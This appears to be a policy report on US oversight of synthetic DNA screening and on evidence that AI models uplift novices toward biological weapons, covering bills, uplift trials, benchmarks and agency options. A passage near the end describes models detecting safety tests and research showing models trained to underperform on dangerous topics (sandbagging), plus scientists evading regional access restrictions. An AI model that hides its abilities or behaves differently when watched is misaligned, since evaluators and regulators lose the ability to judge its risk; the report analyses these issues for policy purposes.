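The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. The policy should be in full force by October 2027. NIST has to finish its standards well before then, because it needs them to verify tools, and suppliers need a verified tool to qualify. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted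 that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

The government enforces the policy mainly through its grants. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. As with the July policy on dangerous research, falsely assuring compliance could also lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects this to create a lot of work for their biosafety officers.

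The policy's requirements do not apply to laboratories that take no federal life sciences money. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI points out that it cannot require them to. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker would look for such a supplier.

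The policy also puts no direct duty on AI developers. If a supplier stopped an order for a virus that an AI model had designed, the FBI might hear about it, but the developer could keep distributing the model unchanged.

### Two bills with different aims

Congress could extend screening to private buyers. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to the White House science office to ask what further legal authority it needed to oversee DNA synthesis (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The November policy relies on the White House's existing authority over federal money.

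The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would require the commerce secretary to issue regulations making DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it with Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the requirement would cover every supplier that sells to US customers, and the bill provides for audits and for tests in which people try to defeat the screening.

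Fleetwood's newsletter article *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, which is hostile to the bill, gives maximum penalties of $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Fleetwood objects that the government would gain control over the sequences scientists need to make vaccines. This objection is a reason to be careful about delaying or refusing orders, though screening is meant to let legitimate customers buy such sequences while stopping others.

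The bill would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST, where developers could test biosecurity tools and officials could try out more flexible ways of making policy. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes it as a way for the rules to keep up with the science. A sandbox could help with AI-designed DNA, because NIST could try a new detection method before the Commerce Department required every supplier to buy it.

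S. 3741 would also give the White House 90 days to assess federal biosecurity oversight more broadly, including who is responsible for what and whether existing measures work. The White House would then plan how to fix any problems and begin doing so as far as current law allowed. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) calls the deadline ambitious but supports the review. It argues that officials have rarely evaluated biosecurity rules, and that some rules would not have prevented the incidents that led to them. The review could recommend action on privately funded experiments, which screening alone can't control once the DNA has arrived.

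The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), H.R. 3029, is much milder. Representatives Andrea Salinas (D-OR) and Rich McCormick (R-GA) introduced it in April 2025. Under the bill, NIST would research how to make screening more accurate and reliable, and how to protect databases of dangerous sequences. It would also bring together companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices, then report to Congress within 18 months of the group's first meeting.

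H.R. 3029 doesn't require suppliers to screen DNA orders. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents this as an advantage in its summary, which describes stronger biosecurity "without regulation". The House sent the bill to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50.

The November policy has since given NIST much of the same work, so the bill's most useful contribution might be its budget. The bill would authorise $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031. But that money would come out of funds Congress has already authorised for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

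| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 | H.R. 3029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose orders suppliers must screen | Orders from recipients of federal life sciences funding | All US customers' orders | Nobody's |
| What NIST would do | Set standards and verify screening tools | Run a sandbox for testing tools and policies | Research standards and convene a consortium |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding | Fines | None |
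| Duties on AI developers | None directly | None in its main provisions | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Not enacted; lapses on 3 January | Passed the House; lapses on 3 January unless enacted |

The two bills could work together, since a mandate needs good standards and voluntary standards have little effect on suppliers that ignore them. A newer bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, is also meant to make DNA synthesis more secure. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

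NTI wants the sponsors to merge H.R. 10197 with S. 3741 and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. The Commerce Department would then have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years. If the law passed in early 2027, the rules would be due in early 2028, a few months after the November policy takes full effect. Suppliers that had already qualified under the policy could probably adapt quickly.

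### The June open letter and the cost to small firms

An open letter of 3 June 2026 showed how broad support for a mandate had become. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Some members of the IGSC also signed. The letter asked Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it, and to require suppliers to keep records. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces its request that Congress act in the current session, which is almost over.

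Some of the signatories would benefit from the law they asked for. Suppliers that already screen would no longer lose sales to competitors that don't. AI companies would gain a safeguard against misuse of their models, while other companies did the work and bore most of the cost. An AI company's support for DNA screening is therefore little evidence of whether it would accept duties of its own, though these interests don't make the proposal wrong. Anthropic, which signed the letter, has also proposed duties for AI companies.

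A mandate could burden small biotechnology firms more than large ones. A supplier needs screening software and trained staff however few orders it receives, so the cost per order is higher for a small company. Small customers could also suffer, because a start-up with no published research may look more suspicious than a famous university, and a few weeks' delay could use up much of its funding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also lists regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, among the main policy challenges.

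Exempting small suppliers would defeat the purpose, because an attacker could order from one of them. Making compliance cheaper would be better. Hopkins recommends expanding the American industry of outside screening companies, so that small suppliers could buy the service instead of building their own. The November policy already allows suppliers and outside vendors to meet some requirements jointly. Congress could also set a deadline for resolving flagged orders so that legitimate customers don't wait indefinitely.

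State laws could add to the cost. California legislators proposed their own screening mandate in Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits them for acting but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around. The open letter also asked Congress to prevent one. Federal preemption is less contentious here than in AI regulation because the suppliers themselves are asking for a strict federal law to replace the state ones.

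### Benchtop machines and foreign suppliers

A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without placing an order. The November policy therefore requires new machines to run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, with limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework covered the sale of the machines but did not require authorisation for each job.

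Machines already in laboratories are harder to deal with. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, is concerned that people could misuse the many machines now in use, 王 reports. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Congress could pay for a buyback, which would work best soon, while there are fewer machines and most can't reliably make long sequences.

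Federally funded laboratories must buy from the approved list even when the supplier is foreign, and S. 3741 would cover foreign companies that sell to US customers. Hopkins argues that setting conditions on access to the large US market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules, which would make it harder for a supplier to avoid screening by choosing its customers.

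Conditions on market access have no effect on a company that doesn't want American customers or is willing to break American law. A small tube of DNA is also hard to intercept. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* points out that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. An attacker abroad could also buy DNA from a foreign supplier and make a contagious virus without sending any DNA to the United States. American screening would not stop that attack, but neither would American tests of a foreign AI model.

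### Whether screening can replace model assessment

One advantage of screening over model assessment is that officials can measure whether it works by having testers place suspicious orders and count how many suppliers catch them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. It aims for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

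Suppose that exactly 80% of suppliers screen, and that 90% of those catch a particular dangerous order. If the attacker picks a supplier at random, the chance of being caught is:

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The order would get through 28% of the time. A well-informed attacker would do better by picking a supplier that doesn't screen, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. An attacker who guesses wrong may be reported to the FBI, which makes trying one supplier after another risky. Model assessment has no comparable deterrent, since a chatbot's refusal usually has no further consequences for the user.

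Esvelt worries about a customer who spreads purchases among several suppliers, because none of them would see the whole pattern. Central reporting and long-term records could help investigators spot it. A law that only required each supplier to check its own orders would be much weaker.

Screening also can't prevent an attack that needs no synthetic DNA, such as the anthrax letters of 2001. Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and calls screening only one of many tools. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. If an LLM helped someone grow a bacterium they already had, no DNA supplier would receive an order, so screening can't replace testing whether chatbots give that kind of help.

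The case for relying on screening is stronger for biological AI models, because their designs usually have to be synthesised. But according to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect some AI-designed sequences. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how screening companies fixed a weakness that researchers had found in computer tests, before the researchers published it in October 2025. The researchers had not shown that the designs involved would be dangerous. The article argues that screening software needs continual maintenance, which somebody has to pay for. The start-up Radical Numerics says it has built a model that can identify AI-engineered pathogens as well as natural ones.

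Some supporters of screening also want model assessment. NTI has asked Congress for enforceable rules on DNA synthesis and annual funding for CAISI. Anthropic's framework combines duties for developers with measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats. Screening and model assessment can fail for different reasons. A developer might miss a model's dangerous ability, but a DNA supplier could still catch someone trying to use it. An LLM's safeguards might also stop an attacker whose plan involved no DNA order.

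Model assessment can also improve screening. If CAISI found that a new biological model could produce designs that existing screening tools missed, NIST could add similar but harmless designs to its tests of those tools. Without an assessment, screening companies would learn about the problem only by chance. For an open-weight model, an assessment before release would give them time to update their software while the developer still had the only copy.

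## The evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks easier

A duty on AI developers is justified only if AI adds something to what an attacker could already do with a search engine and a laboratory. Researchers have tried to measure this in several ways and got conflicting results. AI models now beat most virologists on written virology tests. But in the only large laboratory trial so far, beginners with LLMs were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet.

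### Tests against human experts

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a Massachusetts nonprofit that studies biological risk. Its 322 questions are about failed experiments, the kind of problem a young scientist would take to an experienced colleague. In 2025, virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%, while the leading model scored 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that this model, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of the virologists.

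Models have improved a good deal since then. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% working alone, about the same as teams of top virologists score.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed past results using item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is and how well it distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The paper found that many tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

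Newer tests are closer to laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that need both biology and programming, such as writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. The agents did best where published knowledge was enough, and less well on a task that required new reasoning.

Agents do worse when the questions come from real experiments. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published procedure to their own experiment, and asked nine models to make the same kind of change. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

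*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision and asked what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist, unlike a beginner, could often supply such a hint. The marking may be a little harsh because it was based on what the laboratory actually decided, and another choice might have been just as good.

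Even these tests use tidier records than ordinary laboratory work produces. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built on charts and images selected for scientific papers can miss the ambiguity of that work. No test of this kind involves a human user, who would have to get the relevant information from the model, recognise wrong answers and carry out the advice.

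### Beginners at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without LLMs. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each.

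Beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had scores for such experts.

The relative gain was large, but the commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that average accuracy rose only from about 5% to about 17%, so most answers were still wrong. The comparison with experts is also imperfect, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. But the models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help available. People who learn to use the models better could therefore gain more, even if the models stop improving.

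Safeguards didn't get in the way much. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information with potential for misuse.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran a much harder test in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either LLMs and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

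The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. The models' developers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so the trial measured how much the models helped without them.

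The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The results do not show that LLMs made people even slightly less likely to succeed. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large drop in success about as well as a large rise. If two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could easily change the result.

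The trial was too small for such a difficult task. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, while most studies aim for at least 80%.

The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the effect was positive at about 86%. They did this analysis after finding that low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

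In the same model, the ratio for the three core tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 beginners would succeed without LLMs, the central estimate implies that 87 would succeed with them, with an interval from 46 to 155. A member of Congress might reasonably ignore a fall to 46 and worry a great deal about a rise to 155, but the trial can't rule out either. It does make a very large effect unlikely, and LLMs in mid-2025 were not making most beginners competent at virology.

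LLMs also seemed to help with intermediate steps. People with LLMs were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of those with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Those with LLMs also succeeded about six days sooner.

Experts had expected a much larger share of the LLM group to succeed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good track records, to predict the outcome. The median prediction was that 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40%. Much of the public debate relies on expert opinion about what a beginner could do, so these errors are a good reason for more trials.

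The participants' work was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. They had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. They also often used the models poorly. For example, four in ten of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have interpreted it.

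### Whether newer models would help more

The participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and developers released four new frontier models during the trial. The result, published in February 2026, therefore applies to models that people had largely stopped using by then.

SecureBio and RAND have since looked at why the mid-2025 models didn't help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compared conversation records with laboratory notebooks for one task, choosing suitable pieces of DNA and joining them. The original study recorded 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that they had failed at the manual work. However, the notebooks showed that many had requested several wrong pieces along with the right ones, and that only 29 people used both the right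 pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on step could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% based on the original figures. Much of the failure came earlier, at a step that people could do entirely on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

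This is a good reason to expect more uplift from present models, but it doesn't measure that uplift. A person who gets the right advice can still spoil the experiment, and those who chose well may also have had better manual skills. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 result, but before the reanalysis came out, the forecasters expected 7% of an LLM group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

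### Trials of attack planning

Two later studies asked beginners to write plans for an attack. The larger, a joint project of Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, was *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026). It had 527 non-experts take the role of an attacker and write plans, with 139 of them working on biology. Some worked with an unreleased model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing how each had been produced.

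The researchers defined "material" uplift in advance as an improvement that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for people who planned from scratch and for people who revised an existing plan. Biology showed no material uplift, and showed the least sign of uplift among the four fields. Only radiological weapons met the threshold. Amazon changed the model's training and filters before its wider release, and reported that the model then passed a second test.

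The specialists had to guess whether a plan would work, because testing one would be unethical. Their guesses may be as unreliable as the predictions about the Active Site trial. The double requirement is also demanding, because a model that greatly helped people write a first plan but added little to a plan they had already made would not have met it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller trial, in which beginners spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with either a new model called Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The report concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The developer acknowledges that the sample was small, one result was a significant outlier, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Because both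 groups used an AI model, the trial could show at most whether Beam was more dangerous than Kimi K3, not whether either was more dangerous than a search engine.

| Study | Who took part | What they did | Compared with | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Solved problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | Internet only | No significant difference; wide uncertainty |
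| Gupta and colleagues | 139 non-experts in biology | Wrote attack plans | Internet only | No material uplift by the study's rule |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of beginners | Wrote a plan in five hours | Another AI model | Inconclusive |

### What developers report about their own models

AI companies have been more cautious than the trials might seem to justify. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its most capable models as "High" risk in biology, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a beginner make a known biological threat. It did this as a precaution, without firm evidence that the models had reached that level. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year, and all three companies said they could no longer rule out that their models could give this kind of help, Hindustan Times reports.

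A "High" rating therefore means that the developer's tests could no longer provide evidence that the model was safe. It is not a finding that the model has enabled anyone to do something they otherwise couldn't. When models scored below experts on written tests, a company could cite the scores as evidence of safety. After models began to outscore experts, companies needed other evidence, but laboratory trials take longer than most release schedules allow.

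Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, distinguish between help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

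That statement is consistent with the Active Site trial, which tested beginners. A trained team can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. In an exercise for its Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even their best plans were not fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may also gain more than complete beginners. They are far fewer than beginners but need much less help. No large laboratory trial has tested them, and METR expects such a trial to be considerably harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

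Outside experts hired by AI companies to test their chatbots have given some alarming accounts. David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it" about a hypothetical attack, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real harm.

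Neither side's claim shows how much the chatbot added. Relman is an expert and could judge the answers, but a beginner might not be able to. The companies, in their reply, assume that anyone who could read the information could also have found it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting said there is a stark difference between asking one question to get everything put together and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success.

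Evidence about real users is scarcer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the working scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 report also got around restrictions that block access to its models in certain regions. Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm. The episode shows that people with training can get around the safeguards, and it may also show that the safeguards hinder legitimate research enough to make doing so worthwhile. It doesn't show that the models gave the scientists anything they couldn't have worked out themselves.

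### Biological AI models since 2025

In a March 2025 study, the National Academies found that specialised biological models could already help to design simple things, such as toxins. The models were much less able to make an existing virus more dangerous, partly because scientists had little suitable data to train them on. They couldn't design a new virus at all.

The last of these findings is now out of date. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the genomes researchers designed with the Evo models produced working viruses that killed bacteria. The team had tested about 300 designs, so roughly 95% failed.

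It is uncertain how far this applies to human viruses. The team started from a well-studied bacterial virus with one of the smallest genomes known, and could test hundreds of designs cheaply and safely in dishes of bacteria. Someone designing a human virus would have no comparable way of learning which designs worked, because tests on cells in a dish can't establish whether a disease will spread between people. The academies' finding about making existing viruses more dangerous has held up better. The retrained version of Evo 2 was only slightly better than chance at recognising mutations that help a virus escape immunity.

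MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery tool, run in reverse, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. That number can sound more threatening than it is, because it counts predictions rather than substances anyone had made, and the molecules were chemicals, not biological agents. The article adds that many scientists think existing precautions are sufficient.

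An attacker with a laboratory needs only one design that works, though sceptics are right that most fail. A model that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in 20 makes it practical to find a working design by trial and error, at least where testing is easy. This risk comes more from trained scientists than from beginners.

LLMs could eventually weaken that distinction by running the biological models for users. RAND has assessed how well seven LLM agents choose a suitable biological tool for a task, and has studied in detail how they handle two of these tools. It believes that agents operating the tools independently could create a wide range of risks.

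### Hands-on skill

The main scientific argument against a high estimate of the risk is that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Experiments fail for reasons that manuals don't list, and an experienced scientist notices things that a beginner wouldn't think to mention to a chatbot.

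Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an undocumented failure. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so basic competence is common. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

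In the Active Site trial, the researchers expected beginners to find growing cells difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a practised eye, but more than half managed it without any AI. Only about 6% of all participants completed the core sequence, however, so learning the separate skills is not enough. The trial lasted only eight weeks. A determined person might take a year, and nobody has measured how many beginners would succeed in that time.

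The claim about the simplest route is harder to check because publishing the full evidence for it would mean publishing instructions for following it. Outsiders must therefore partly trust an organisation whose work is to warn about biological risk. The opposite claim, that every route needs years of experience, is no easier to prove in public.

Even if tests of AI models measure skill accurately, they cannot show how many people want to carry out a biological attack. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that people should begin by asking why terrorism is so rare. Few people want to carry out such an attack, and those who do rarely have the necessary training. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI could give the missing ability to a potentially large number of malicious people, though nobody knows how many there are.

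The forecasters' answers give some idea of how beginners' skill might affect the risk of an outbreak. They put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%, and lowered this to 0.2% after learning the trial's result. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which LLMs made beginners five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate was 0.7%. So they expected a fivefold rise in beginners' success to roughly double the risk from their first estimate. The increase may have been smaller than fivefold partly because the question included laboratory accidents, which don't depend on beginners. These estimates are guesses, and the forecasters had greatly overestimated the effect of LLMs in the trial.

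### What a law could rely on

Congress might decide that the evidence justifies requiring tests. Using the results to restrict a model is harder, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. A tester may write poor prompts, give up early or use a version of the model that refuses to answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on one set of tasks, they scored refusals as zero. This is a reasonable way to measure what a user would get, but it understates the model's knowledge. New tools built around a model can also make it more useful months after its release. A statute could require testers to use a version without safeguards and to report how hard they tried to get good answers.

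Tests can also overstate ability because their questions leak onto the internet. Models may learn the answers during training, and some of Zhang's participants found test questions posted online in full.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that someone was probably testing it. If a model is more careful during tests, testers will overrate its safeguards. In 2024, researchers led by Teun van der Weij showed that language models could be told or trained to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while performing normally on others. That is different from a model deciding to hide its abilities, but a developer that wanted its model to look safe could do the same thing, and an outside tester who saw only the answers might not notice.

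Developers currently usually decide for themselves which test results are bad enough to cause concern. Amazon staff helped choose the rule by which Amazon's model passed in biology, and OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the definitions behind their own ratings. These choices may be sensible, and setting the threshold in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did, prevents a company from changing it after seeing the score. But the results aren't comparable across developers. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's model report met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

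Who has the burden of proof could matter more than the threshold itself. If a law restricted any model shown to double a beginner's chance of success, the mid-2025 models would pass, because the Active Site trial did not show a doubling. If the law instead required developers to show that their models did not double it, the same models would fail on the same data, because the trial's interval extends to 2.62. The first rule would reward companies for running small, uninformative trials, while the second could keep a harmless model off the market because its trial was too small.

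Congress could avoid some of this by setting a minimum standard for the trial. By the usual formula, a study would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than three times the size of Active Site's groups. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year of concentrated work, so no developer could run one like it for every release.

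METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker tests in between. The trials would show whether the quick tests still predict how people perform in a laboratory. This works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't suit open-weight models. Finding people who can run such studies is harder than finding the money. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for instance, has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because so much of its budget depends on those companies, the lab may have trouble convincing others that it can judge their models impartially.

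Publishing full results could help an attacker, but keeping them secret would make it hard to challenge a restriction based on them. The Active Site team found a workable compromise. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks before authorising publication, and the paper gives the design, the number of participants and the completion rates. However, one board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that helped pay for the trial. Congress could require developers to publish the same kind of information, along with their rule for what counts as a bad result, and let reviewers with security clearance see the questions and transcripts.

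## Which federal agency should run the assessments

Finding out whether an AI model could help with a biological weapon takes virologists, AI engineers, intelligence about possible attackers, and access to the model. No federal agency has all of these. The main civilian candidates are ASPR in the health department, CAISI in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, and the Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The Energy Department includes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

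| | ASPR | CAISI and NIST | Energy and NNSA | Homeland Security's weapons office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority today | Statutory duty to assess health threats; no power over AI developers | NIST has a statute but CAISI doesn't; developers take part by choice | Strong powers over nuclear secrets; no power to demand AI models | Set up by statute, with a time limit; no power over AI developers |
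| Biological expertise | Strong | Limited; borrows from other agencies | Strong in some laboratories | Mostly in detecting an attack |
| Ability to test AI models | Little | Strong | Strong, with its own supercomputers | Little |
| Access to classified information | Some | Some, through other agencies | Extensive | Extensive |
| Staff and budget | Billions of dollars, mostly for vaccines, drugs and stockpiles | Small team; about $15 million this year | Over 40,000 laboratory researchers, on all subjects | Busy with training and detection; department has lost counterterrorism staff |

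### CAISI has the testers but little authority

CAISI is the obvious choice for testing models because it already tests them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think its small staff includes some of the best technical talent in Washington. But FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has never authorised CAISI. The executive branch created it and can rename, move or close it.

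The administration used that freedom repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. According to Transformer, this was partly because the White House disliked Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By October it had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of the documents Congress is working from use the older name.

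CAISI may also be moving closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics fear the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, but a larger budget wouldn't help much if CAISI couldn't report unfavorable findings.

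CAISI had little influence even when it had tested a model. It seems to have tested one of the restricted Anthropic models days before the government's June restriction took effect. Transformer concludes that the evaluations barely affected the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. No official or company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

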